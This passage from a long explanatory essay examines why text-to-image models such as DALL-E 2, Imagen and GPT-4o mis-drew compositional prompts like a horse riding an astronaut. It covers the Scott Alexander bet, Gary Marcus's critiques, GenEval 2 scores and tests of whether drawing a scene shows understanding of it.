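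The evidence is mixed on whether models draw a scene badly because its reverse is common. The paper's abstract reports this effect, and it was large for prompts already in the more common order. But the astronaut and horse dispute was about the rarer order, where the effect was small and not statistically significant. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledged that they had found no strong evidence that the model draws a horse riding an astronaut badly because the opposite is common. The gap between the two orders was also modest, since ratings averaged 0.50 for the more common order and 0.46 for the rarer one.

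For prompts that never appeared in the captions, the usual roles of the words mattered more. Ratings fell by 0.19 when the subject of the prompt was ten times as common as the object of other sentences. A prompt for a ball chasing a dog may fail because balls are usually chased, thrown or caught, regardless of how many pictures show dogs chasing balls. Similarly, horses are more familiar as mounts than as riders.

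The study can't prove that frequency caused the differences, because common scenes may also be simpler to draw. The counts are rough too. The software found a combination in only about 10% of captions, and when the researchers checked 100 of these by hand, 36 were mistakes.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 also uses a CLIP-type text encoder, so training frequency and weak text encoding could have combined to cause the errors. If the encoded prompt only weakly indicates who is riding whom, the image model defaults to the arrangement that is most common in its training data.

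If frequency is the main cause, more training data should improve images of scenes that people often photograph and describe, while unusual combinations lag behind. Collecting enough examples of every combination would be impractical. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, a subject, verb and object can be combined in about 100 million ways. Lovering and Pavlick found about 50 million different combinations in 134 million sentences, an average of fewer than three sentences for each.

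A model might draw a rare combination correctly by generalizing from similar scenes. Some combinations that appeared no more than ten times came out well, and Lovering and Pavlick suggested, but did not test, that pictures of dogs biting bones might help a model draw a hound chewing a stick.

### The argument from missing syntactic structure

Marcus thought the problem lay deeper than either the choice of encoder or the supply of pictures. His argument can be laid out in three premises:

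1. The models represent a prompt as a string of words and not as a hierarchy of phrases, such as the trees that linguists draw.
2. No step in the process derives such a hierarchy.
3. A system can be fully sensitive to the way syntax affects meaning only if it derives syntactic structure.

He concluded that expecting full sensitivity from these models was "wishful thinking". The third premise is implicit in his essay. He also saw no principled reason to think that Imagen differed from DALL-E 2 in any relevant way.

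The usual reply is that a network can learn structure that nobody programmed. The second premise is true if "step" means a parser that engineers built, but the third requires only that the system derive the structure somehow. A Transformer receives each word along with its position. In "a red cube on top of a blue cube," one layer could learn to combine each noun with the adjective before it, giving one representation for a red cube and another for a blue cube. A later layer could learn that whatever comes before "on top of" belongs above whatever comes after. The result would contain what the image model needs without the network building a parse tree.

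There is evidence that something like this happens. CLIP's text encoder has no parser, but Koishigarina and colleagues could read the color of each object from its embeddings almost perfectly, even for color-object pairings that the probe hadn't been trained on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also got their improvement from reordered captions without a parser. In *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (2023), researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with mismatched image-caption pairs and compared it with the original on 104 prompts from DrawBench. One of the researchers judged the fine-tuned version better almost twice as often as the original, but this is weak evidence because the judge wasn't independent and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

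The reply shows that a parser isn't necessary for some sensitivity to structure, but Marcus's claim was about full sensitivity. A rule that joins each noun to the adjective before it works for the cubes but fails for "a cube that is blue, unlike the red one below it." Thrush and colleagues cited earlier research showing that Transformers trained on text are often surprisingly insensitive to word order. A network may therefore learn shortcuts that work for common sentences but fail on complicated ones.

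Marcus's argument implies that larger models will keep making structural errors, especially in long or unusual sentences, until someone adds a component that derives structure. The reply implies that they will keep improving without one, as long as training rewards getting the structure right. The word "fully" makes Marcus's argument hard to refute, because any remaining error is consistent with it. But improvement counts against the stronger claim that models without a parser do little more than match keywords. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* reports that the later DALL-E 3 did far better than DALL-E 2 on simple relations.

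### What the evidence from 2022 could separate

The most informative comparison was between T5-XXL and CLIP as text encoders for Imagen. Saharia and colleagues found that raters preferred the T5 version for matching the prompt in all 11 DrawBench categories. Neither version had a parser, and the team reported no difference in the training images, so the choice of encoder must have caused at least some of the errors.

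In the version with CLIP's encoder, Saharia and colleagues gave the image model a separate embedding for each word or piece of a word, taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer, instead of one embedding for the whole prompt. DALL-E 2 lacked this advantage. Compressing the prompt into a single list of numbers can't have been CLIP's only weakness.

However, T5 also won in categories that don't involve binding colors to objects, such as rare words and misspellings. Its greater size and larger body of training text may simply have made it better at language in general. Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculated that T5 explained Imagen's better results on compositional prompts.

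In a second comparison, GLIDE assigned colors better than DALL-E 2, even though its text encoder was trained on captioned images rather than a large body of text. DALL-E 2's decoder was a modified GLIDE, and the main addition was the CLIP embedding. This suggests a problem with generating images from CLIP embeddings, apart from any general benefit of a strong language model. Together with the reconstruction test, this comparison makes CLIP the best-supported explanation for why DALL-E 2 in particular mixed up the cubes.

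Even with a better encoder, Imagen still struggled with DrawBench's unusual interactions, such as a horse riding an astronaut, although Saharia and colleagues noted that it often produced some good pictures of a panda making latte art. Such scenes are rare in photographs, so training frequency is a natural explanation. But the prompts also depend on who does what to whom, so the lack of syntactic structure could contribute to the errors too.

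CLIP and frequency are weaker explanations for Parti's trouble with left and right, since Parti did not generate images from CLIP embeddings and neither arrangement should be more familiar than the other. Marcus's argument would explain the trouble, and so would a lack of useful captions, since people who post a photograph rarely say which object is on the left.

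## How far later models corrected the failures

By late 2026, image models could draw simple scenes that DALL-E 2 and Imagen had got wrong, including a horse riding an astronaut. This took longer than many forecasters had expected. Crowded scenes remained difficult, and the best model in a demanding test published in December 2025 got about a third of the prompts completely right.

### A bet on five prompts

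In June 2022, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten guessed that DALL-E 2's trouble combining things in a scene would go away with "a few months of future research," and that a slightly better language model would solve most of it. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, because he thought such scenes required an internal model of the world and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete," meaning about as hard as building general AI. On that view, a model that could reliably draw these scenes would be a sign that general AI had arrived.

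The two bet $100 on terms described in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). On 1 June 2025, they would run five prompts on the best image model available, generating ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Some models would not generate images of people, so robots could take their place.

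DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. In September 2022, Alexander declared victory in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had let him try the prompts on its unreleased models, Imagen and Parti. He counted three successes for Imagen, none for Stable Diffusion, and two for Parti, whose third correct picture didn't count because it was the eleventh image.

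Many readers thought Alexander had been too generous to Imagen, and he later withdrew his claim. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI systems, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat in a top hat. The ten split evenly on the llama, because the supposed bell on its tail looked more like a globe on its rear. The pictures for the other three prompts clearly failed. Surge AI also had raters guess the prompts from the pictures alone. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail, which suggests that knowing the prompts had helped Alexander see them.

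In January 2024, Edwin Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reported a second round of judging at Surge AI. Midjourney produced no correct image in 50 attempts, while DALL-E 3 passed on two prompts. Late that year, Alexander unofficially gave Google's Imagen 3 three out of five, and another user counted four. Alexander couldn't reach Chen to confirm the result, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

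On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, which then generated ChatGPT's images. Alexander counted five successes, all on the first try, and Gwern agreed that he had won. The basketball looked somewhat orange, but Gwern accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

| Scene | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
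|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in the raven's mouth | Failed | 0 of 10 | Failed | Passed |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Passed | 9 of 10 | Passed | Passed |
| Digital art: child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Disputed | 0 of 10 | Passed | Passed |
| 3D render: astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick | Failed | 0 of 10 | Failed | Passed |
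| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | Failed | 2 of 10 | Passed | Passed |
| Score | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Judge | Surge AI's raters | Surge AI's raters | Alexander | Alexander and Gwern |

The standard for winning was low in one respect, since three correct images out of 50 could be enough. A model that got about 7% of images right on every prompt would have had an even chance of winning. GPT-4o did much better, getting all five prompts right on the first try. A model that was right only half the time on such prompts would have had about a 3% chance of doing that.

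GPT-4o could not do most of the intellectual work that people do, so drawing these five scenes was not AI-complete. Vitor's original claim was about truly solving the problem, and success on five prompts can't show that it was truly solved. Alexander's first forecast was also wrong, because he expected the problem to last months and, by the standard he accepted, it lasted more than two years.

### Forecasts for 2023

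Many forecasters expected Alexander to win by the end of 2023. Eighty-five people answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), which also required Chen to be satisfied with the result. Their combined forecast was 90%, but the answer was no. Alexander later gave a lower figure, 62%, which he attributed to prediction market users.

Neither figure is dated, so they may come from different sites or different times of the year. The date matters because DALL-E 3 came out in autumn 2023. If the 90% was the forecast when the question closed on 31 December, forecasters who could already see DALL-E 3's pictures misjudged how strictly Chen would grade them. If it was from January, forecasters overestimated how fast the models would improve.

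A 62% forecast should fail 38% of the time, so a miss at that level is unremarkable. A miss at 90% is worse, but a single one doesn't show that a group is generally overconfident. The question was one of fifty in Alexander's forecasting contest for 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* reports that Metaculus placed in the 99.5th percentile overall, so even forecasters with a very good record were at least a year too early about image models.

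### Marcus's reply

A day after Alexander announced his win in July 2025, Marcus responded in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but objected to the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that success on a few prompts doesn't show a general ability, because prompts discussed in public can end up in the training data and developers can create extra examples to fix problems they know about.

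Marcus then tried new prompts and found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. In one prompt, he asked for five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed in all four attempts. In the first image, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in large language models.

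A few weeks earlier, in *Image generation*, Marcus had tried his 2022 prompts on Google's new Imagen 4. It was much better at writing text, but it failed all four times to draw a horse riding an astronaut. It got the Berkeley laboratory's stack of colored blocks nearly right. It also couldn't draw a watch showing 3:20, which Marcus linked to watches in advertisements usually showing 10:10. OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his old examples. But when he asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, the tree grew out of the monkey, and further requests didn't fix it.

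### Did the models just learn the prompts?

Marcus's new prompts were unfamiliar, but they were also harder than Alexander's. Most of Alexander's prompts have one odd detail, such as lipstick on a fox, while the stage prompt gives each of five characters an unusual feature and puts them in a fixed order. GPT-4o might have failed because the prompt was unfamiliar or because it had too many requirements.

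A fairer test would change the words but keep the difficulty the same. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked ChatGPT for a purple sphere on a red prism on a blue cube, with a white cylinder nearby. The picture was correct, as was one of a horse riding a cowboy, but ChatGPT made many errors on Marcus's prompt about a woman with a watch. Another commenter suspected that GPT-4o had benefited from public discussion of the bet, and suggested replacing the astronaut and fox with a diver holding a rabbit that wears eyeshadow. The commenter later called the resulting picture convincing. Alexander appears to have replied that models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty, but the reply includes no figures.

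These trials were informal, and the first reader wasn't certain which model had generated the pictures. The results still make it unlikely that GPT-4o had learned only the five famous prompts. Imagen 4 failed with the horse and astronaut even though Google had known about that prompt for three years, which shows that publicity doesn't guarantee a fix.

The failures with watches probably have a different cause from the failures with colored blocks. "3:20" is structurally simple, but pictures of watches overwhelmingly show another time. Readers described similar trouble with wineglasses filled to the brim and people drawing with their left hand. Training frequency explains these failures better than missing syntax does.

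Marcus had stronger evidence that complicated prompts remained a problem. Alexander had found this too when he asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper, with a basketball under one arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The picture was nearly right, but the raven's perch didn't join the fox's body properly. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away when models could plan a picture, draw part of it and check it against the prompt.

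Another commenter said that when a prompt described two people and their interaction, every generator the commenter knew of mixed up the people's traits, got the interaction wrong, or both. Users had already noticed this failure in DALL-E 2.

Marcus's prediction for 2027 is hard to judge without a limit on how long people may search for failures, because even a model that fails on one ambitious prompt in a thousand will produce counterexamples for anyone patient enough. A more useful standard, based on his own search, is whether someone can find, in an hour, half a dozen failures that would be obvious to a teenager. Finding them would show that the models were still unreliable, but not that the cause was inherent in language models, because slow progress on a solvable problem would look the same.

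### Tests with many prompts

Larger tests avoid the problem of arguing from a few chosen examples. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (March 2025) repeats on DALL-E 3 a 2022 test of how well DALL-E 2 depicted simple relations. The researchers generated ten images for each of 75 prompts, and participants selected the ones that matched the prompt. DALL-E 3 did better on every relation. For "in," "on" and "near," participants accepted more than 80% of DALL-E 3's images on average, compared with less than 40% of DALL-E 2's.

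The researchers then reversed 30 of the prompts, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. DALL-E 3 did significantly worse on the reversed versions. Its performance dropped sharply for "chasing," "in" and "on," but hardly at all for "near" and "touching," where reversing the nouns doesn't change the scene. The pattern resembles the trouble earlier models had with "a horse riding an astronaut."

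The researchers attributed the drop to how unlikely the reversed scenes were to appear in the training data. To check this, they used a language model to estimate each prompt's plausibility. The correlation between plausibility and people's judgments was only 0.09, which would account for less than 1% of the variation. Unfamiliarity may still matter, since a language model's estimate is an indirect measure of what appears in pictures, but the correlation is weak support for that explanation.

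DALL-E 3 also had trouble with two relations at once, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder, and did poorly on most of the combinations. The model was already more than a year old when the paper appeared, so its results don't show what the best models of 2025 could do.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) first tested newer models on GenEval, a widely used test from 2023 with 553 prompts about objects, colors, numbers and positions. Software normally grades the pictures, but Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments and found that the software had become unreliable. It scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana model, at 75.4%, while people scored the same pictures at 93.1%. The software was trained to recognize objects in ordinary photographs, and newer models often show them in less typical ways.

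Gemini's score from human raters rose to 96.7% when the prompts were more detailed. The basic skills that GenEval tests were therefore close to solved, and the team wrote a harder test, GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts, each with three to ten elements, which can be objects, properties, numbers or relations. Software combined the elements at random, producing requests for scenes such as four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. A picture passes only if every element is right.

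The table shows the scores people gave six of the eight models. The scores are for the detailed versions of the prompts, except for the first two models, which had not been trained with them.

| Model | GenEval | GenEval 2, single elements | GenEval 2, whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 33.7% | 2.5% |
| SDXL | 56.6% | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92.8% | 69.7% | 19.0% |
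| FLUX.1 dev | 95.3% | 80.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 96.7% | 84.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 94.8% | 85.3% | 35.8% |

The improvement since Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, is large on all three measures. The models could not have memorized GenEval 2's prompts, because GenEval 2 came out after they did. Developers may have trained on similar prompts, so Marcus could still be right about targeted fixes, but a fix that works for thousands of random combinations is fairly general.

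Ordinary errors on single elements could account for much of the difficulty with whole prompts. Qwen-Image gets 85.3% of elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each element is right with probability q, and errors are independent, a prompt with n elements is entirely right with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.853, this is 62% for three elements and 20% for ten. The average over all the prompt lengths in GenEval 2 is about 38%, close to the measured 35.8%.

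Independent errors on single elements explain only part of the drop in scores on longer prompts. On the most complex prompts, the four best models scored close to zero on average, while independent errors at their average rate would have left roughly a tenth of the pictures correct. Mistakes on single elements must therefore become more common, or be spread across more of the pictures, as prompts get longer.

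The remaining errors were also of the kinds seen in 2022. Kamath and colleagues found that the models drew objects well but still struggled with numbers, positions and verbs, and that many of the wrong properties they gave objects belonged to another object in the prompt. Qwen-Image got 99% of objects right but only 60% of relative positions. The best of these models got about two in three GenEval 2 prompts at least partly wrong, so Marcus was right that counterexamples were easy to find in 2025.

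Tests from 2026 are harder to interpret. In April, *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a paper on a new image model, reported automatic GenEval scores of 0.87 for Nucleus-Image and Qwen-Image and 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1. Given what Kamath and colleagues found about the grading software, these differences are too small to rank the models. Scores on object position vary more, from 0.22 for FLUX.1 dev to 0.85 for Nucleus-Image. But the software can mark correct pictures wrong because it compares boxes drawn around the objects. It may reject a picture of a suitcase under a table, for example, because the boxes overlap too much.

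*SANEval* (2026), which introduces a test that isn't limited to a fixed list of objects, still describes current systems as having problems with colors and other properties, spatial relations and numbers. It was published in February, before the two image models that OpenAI released later that year.

### Image models in 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the model can research a request and plan the composition, including where things should go, before it starts drawing. Paying subscribers also get a mode that checks the finished picture. Within 12 hours of its release, the model led every category of Image Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between pictures, by 242 points over Google's Nano Banana 2. On the Elo scale that such leaderboards usually use, that lead means voters would prefer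 its picture to Nano Banana 2's about 80% of the time. Votes reflect how attractive a picture is as well as how well it fits the prompt, so the lead doesn't measure compositional accuracy.

Willison (2026) gives a more direct example. He informally tests models by having them draw a pelican riding a bicycle. A reader combined this test with Marcus's example and asked Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The picture has all three relations in the right order, though the astronaut has oddly grasping toes and the model added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS." Both original tests were famous by then, but the combination was much less likely to be in the training data. Because this is a single picture that someone chose to post, it shows that the model could draw the scene but not how often it would succeed.

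OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026) announced a faster successor. OpenAI said the new model kept to the requested composition and details more reliably as instructions became more specific, but the announcement gives no success rates for complicated prompts. Developers can choose between two versions, Flare for most purposes and Sunburst for slower, more precise work.

Google's most recent update was similar. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company began moving its image editor to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November. The new model draws cleaner text and is less likely to make changes the user didn't ask for.

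Both companies' announcements are largely about editing one part of a picture without disturbing the rest. In 2022, users had trouble getting the right objects into the right places at all, so this shift is reasonable evidence of progress on ordinary requests. The compositional scores from Kamath and colleagues don't cover these newer models, and it remains uncertain how much better they handle crowded scenes.

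### Better captions and clearer prompts

The improvement came partly from training on more detailed captions. The captions people post with pictures online often leave out things like position and color, so OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed ones and used them to train DALL-E 3.

In ordinary use, GPT-4 could expand a user's prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. When researchers tested DALL-E 3 on simple relations, they turned this off and kept only images generated from their exact wording. DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 in that test must therefore have come from the image model and its training. Better training captions are a likely reason, although the two models also differed in other ways.

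Rewriting prompts improved results further. Kamath and colleagues ran the same image models with the original prompts and with longer versions that spelled out the scene, and people judged both sets of pictures against the original prompts.

| Model | GenEval 2, original prompts | GenEval 2, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Bagel | 16.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 26.8% | 35.8% |
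| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 31.0% | 32.3% |

FLUX.1 dev's score nearly doubled without any change to the model. It could already draw many of the scenes it had been getting wrong, but not from the short prompts. Marcus objected in 2022 that Imagen needed a user to reword the horse and astronaut prompt. If a language model does the rewording automatically, the plain request succeeds, and the objection no longer applies to the system as a whole.

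### Language models that draw

Gemini gained little from rewriting, probably in part because its image generator was already part of a large language model. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes the company's image models as "built on Gemini," and GPT-4o also handled text and images in one system. A combined system doesn't have to pass the request through a single summary like DALL-E 2's CLIP embedding.

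The results from June 2025 fit this explanation. Imagen 4, a dedicated image model, failed the horse and astronaut prompt in the same month that GPT-4o drew all five of Alexander's scenes. Both models came from leading companies with enormous resources, so age and budget can't easily explain the difference. But the comparison is informal and uses different prompts, and the companies' training data surely differed too.

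The next change was reasoning before drawing. Images 2.0 plans the layout first, and its checking mode gives it a chance to catch errors. Nine months earlier, Alexander had said that something close to this would be needed. Planning should help most with long prompts, which require a model to fit many details into one image, but The Next Web's report doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of the model's other improvements.

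### Scaling or a new design

Alexander wrote in 2022 that Imagen's results were some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" would be enough. Simple scaling would mean training a larger model of the same kind on more data, as Google did when it enlarged Parti and found that it followed prompts better. Normal progress is broader and could include almost any change researchers make.

The simple version explains only part of what happened. Better captions changed the training data, and rewriting prompts improved results without changing the image model. Putting image generation inside a language model and adding a planning stage changed the models' design.

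Scaling still mattered indirectly, because it produced the language models that rewrite prompts and plan pictures. Alexander had such models in mind when he guessed that a "slightly better" language model would solve most of the problem, though the improvement was more than slight.

The commenters who thought the problem required an entirely new paradigm beyond language models have less support. The improvements that developers have described use language models, captioned pictures and familiar image-generation methods, and none required the separate parser that Marcus's argument seemed to call for. But OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of Images 2.0, calling it only a "generalist model" or "GPT for images," so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of its improvement came from size and how much from design.

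## Whether drawing a scene shows understanding of it

Newer image models correctly draw many scenes that DALL-E 2 and Imagen got wrong. Whether they understand those scenes depends on what "understand" means, and people in this debate have used the word for at least four abilities.

### Four abilities called understanding

Davis (2022), in *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*, asked DALL-E 2 for a violin with strings but no bridge. The bridge is the small piece of wood that holds the strings away from the body, so without one they would lie flat. To draw this, a model has to work out that "no" applies to the bridge and not to the strings. It has to know how violins look and how they work, at least well enough to represent what the bridge does. It also has to apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar case, because photographs of violins nearly always include a bridge.

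| Ability | What a correct picture shows | What a wrong picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing the prompt | Good evidence if the same words could describe a more familiar scene, weak evidence otherwise | Possibly a misreading, but a bias toward familiar scenes can have the same effect |
| Knowing how things look | Good evidence, especially for unusual viewpoints | A gap in knowledge if the objects look wrong, but not if only their arrangement does |
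| Knowing how things work | Little, unless the picture depends on a mechanism that the prompt leaves out | Little, since a system can have the knowledge and fail to draw it |
| Using knowledge in a new task | Good evidence if the model had to work out the answer | A failure somewhere between finding the answer and drawing it |

Most of the famous prompts of 2022 fully described the picture the user wanted, so they tested whether a model could parse the description and draw how things look. A picture of an astronaut on a horse looks the same whether or not the model has information about how much a horse can carry.

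### The arguments from success and failure

The argument from success starts with a correct picture of a scene that nobody had drawn before. The model can't have copied the picture, so it must have put the parts together itself. That requires information about where each part goes and which parts hide others, and this information amounts to a model of the scene.

A system's drawing is reasonable evidence that it has a model of the scene, if "model" means a layout. But the drawing doesn't show that the system can predict what would happen next, or what would change if someone removed a part.

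Marcus raised a different doubt by comparing DALL-E 2 to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stomping its foot. Hans was watching his master, who unintentionally gave away when to stop. An image model can likewise get the right answer from a cue, such as which arrangement of the objects is most common. To check for this, a tester has to remove the suspected cue, which would mean asking Hans a question when nobody he can see knows the answer, or asking an image model for combinations unlikely to be in its training data. Recent models passed about a third of the randomly combined prompts in Kamath and colleagues' test, so familiar arrangements can't explain all their successes.

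One argument against understanding starts from a model's mistakes. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributed a version about language models to Marcus. According to this argument, GPT makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make, and anything able to model the world would never make them, so GPT lacks that ability and will stay deficient until someone adds it. Alexander replied that people's models of the world are messy too.

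A bad drawing doesn't prove ignorance of its subject. A bicycle mechanic might sketch a chain that misses the rear wheel but still be able to fix a real bicycle. An illustrator might copy a photograph of a bicycle perfectly without knowing what the chain does. A rough diagram of the pedals, chain and wheel could be better evidence of knowing how a bicycle works than a realistic painting.

Poor drawing skill is a less convincing excuse for image models, which draw very well. DALL-E 2's trouble with the violin can't have come from a lack of skill at drawing strings and wood, but it could have come from a strong tendency to draw violins the usual way.

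Another possible excuse is that GPT-4o is like a person with limited working memory, a comparison Alexander made on Astral Codex Ten. He drew an analogy with arithmetic, where models, much like people, could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones. He had doubts about the comparison because he couldn't prove it and the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time. Limited memory would explain why errors become more common in longer prompts, but it can't explain a failure on the seven-word prompt "a violin with strings but no bridge."

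More broadly, Alexander sees no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. In his view, models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call it understanding when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. Even on this view, it matters which patterns a model has learned, and prompts about how objects work are one way to find out.

### Coffee cups, violins and bicycles

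In September 2022, Marcus tested image models with seven prompts about ordinary objects. Some identified a part only by its function, such as the part of a ladder that you stand on. When a reader objected that a prompt should describe a picture and not begin with "draw a," Marcus answered that "draw a house" worked fine. Most of Davis's ten prompts, from the following month, were for objects or animals with unusual parts, such as a rabbit with four ears.

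Marcus and Davis (2024) report in *Don't Ride This Bike!* that DALL-E 2 almost never drew the parts correctly. Its best result on the 17 prompts was two correct images out of four, for a table with a glass top and wooden legs. In November 2024 they repeated the prompts on ChatGPT, which then used DALL-E 3. They gave it three attempts at each prompt and explained what was wrong after each mistake. By their count, it failed all three times on 13 of the prompts.

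Davis (2024) published the complete results in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. Davis (2025) repeated the test under the same title in July 2025, after GPT-4o had gained its own image generator. Only four of the 17 prompts failed, along with one new prompt. Davis also revised the number of failures in 2024 from 13 to 11, so a few of the verdicts depend on how strictly someone judges the pictures.

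| Prompt | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | Two ears, larger each time | Right on the first attempt |
| Violin with strings but no bridge | A bridge in all three images | Right on the first attempt |
| Ladder with a part you stand on labeled | Never clearly labeled a rung | Right on the first attempt |
| White bicycle with green wheels | Green seat and handlebars too | Right on the first attempt |
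| Airplane with eagle's wings | Not quite right in three attempts | Both kinds of wings |
| White bicycle with no wheels | Still had wheels after a correction | The chain was wrong |
| Coffee cup with many holes | Coffee poured out in impossible ways | A full cup that didn't leak |

This was a large improvement in eight months. Marcus and Davis had suggested in 2024 that a fix might need new technology, and the new generator differed substantially from the old one. But Davis ran each prompt only once, and the prompts had been public since 2022, so the results don't show how reliably GPT-4o handles parts in general.

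The text replies are as informative as the pictures. In 2024, ChatGPT wrote that the violin's strings were lying flat against the body, but the image still showed a bridge. The language model stated the relevant fact, but DALL-E 3 didn't draw it. There was a similar mismatch with the coffee cup in 2025, even though GPT-4o was now drawing the pictures itself. GPT-4o explained that a full cup with open holes would leak immediately and proposed adding a solid inner liner. Then it drew almost the same cup again, with no visible liner.

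These wrong pictures therefore show that the system failed to use the knowledge when drawing, not that the whole system lacked it. Davis drew a stronger conclusion from the bicycle without wheels, writing that the AI apparently had no idea that a bicycle chain forms a loop. A picture alone can't establish that, and asking GPT-4o about chains in words would have been a useful check.

Some of the failures also had little to do with function. When asked to color the parts of a bicycle that you push with your feet, GPT-4o failed because one pedal was hidden, but Davis did not object to which parts it colored orange. He had pointed out in 2024 that the coffee cup prompt never asked for coffee, so an empty cup would have avoided the problem.

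The index of Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* listed no later rerun as of May 2026, so these results don't cover the newest image models.

### Generating without comprehending

The mismatch between ChatGPT's words and pictures suggests that producing something and understanding it can be separate abilities. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tested a version of this idea. They proposed that people usually have to understand something before they can produce expert work of that kind, while models trained to imitate expert work can skip this step. For a task t, with g for performance at generating and u for performance at understanding, the hypothesis is

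g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

If a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person should understand it better by more than some meaningful margin ε. The team measured understanding by having a model choose the right answer from several candidates and by asking it questions about generated material.

The results for language fit the hypothesis fairly well. On 10 of 13 datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at generating answers but did worse than people at choosing the right one. GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways.

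The evidence about pictures is much weaker. Midjourney drew the images, but the tests of understanding used other models, including CLIP, so a failure by CLIP to recognize the right picture shows nothing about what Midjourney represents. The team also assumed, without measuring, that people would draw worse than Midjourney. And the image models were less accurate at generating the requested picture than the other models were at choosing it. The hypothesis that machines create pictures better than they understand them could still be true, but testing it properly requires one system that does both.

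### What image generators can perceive

By 2026, researchers could test the generators themselves by having them answer visual questions with pictures. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) created Vision Banana by mixing a small share of computer-vision tasks into the training of Google's Nano Banana Pro. When asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, Vision Banana produces an image from which software can extract the skateboard's outline. It can also draw a map of the distance to everything in a photograph.

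On a test of labeling street scenes, Vision Banana scored 69.9 out of 100, compared with 65.2 for Segment Anything Model 3, a specialist system. It also slightly beat the best specialist at estimating distance, scoring 0.929 to 0.918 on a standard accuracy measure. These comparisons leave out systems trained on each test's own training images, one of which scored 84.2 on the street scenes. Because Vision Banana was made by giving Nano Banana Pro only light extra training, Gabeur and colleagues concluded that Nano Banana Pro already had the visual knowledge and only needed to learn the answer format.

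In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) tested ordinary generators using written instructions and no extra training, on 500 examples from each of 11 benchmarks. Specialist models remained better on familiar kinds of photographs, but the best generators did better on unfamiliar styles and complicated requests. At outlining objects in manga drawings, Nano Banana 2 scored 55.4 and the best specialist 18.0. When identifying the right object required some reasoning, the scores were 70.3 and 62.5.

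This is strong evidence that the best generators know how things look, including in styles where few people have made training data for such tasks, but weaker evidence that they gained this knowledge by learning to draw. Google builds its Nano Banana models on Gemini, a language model that also takes images as input, and other generators did much worse. On requests that require reasoning, GPT-Image-2 scored 41.6 and Seedream 5.0 scored 21.3. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which tried to build a similar system from an openly available image editor, did not match Google's results. Di and colleagues also warn that developers don't disclose their training data, so a generator may have seen related tasks.

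### Solving problems by drawing

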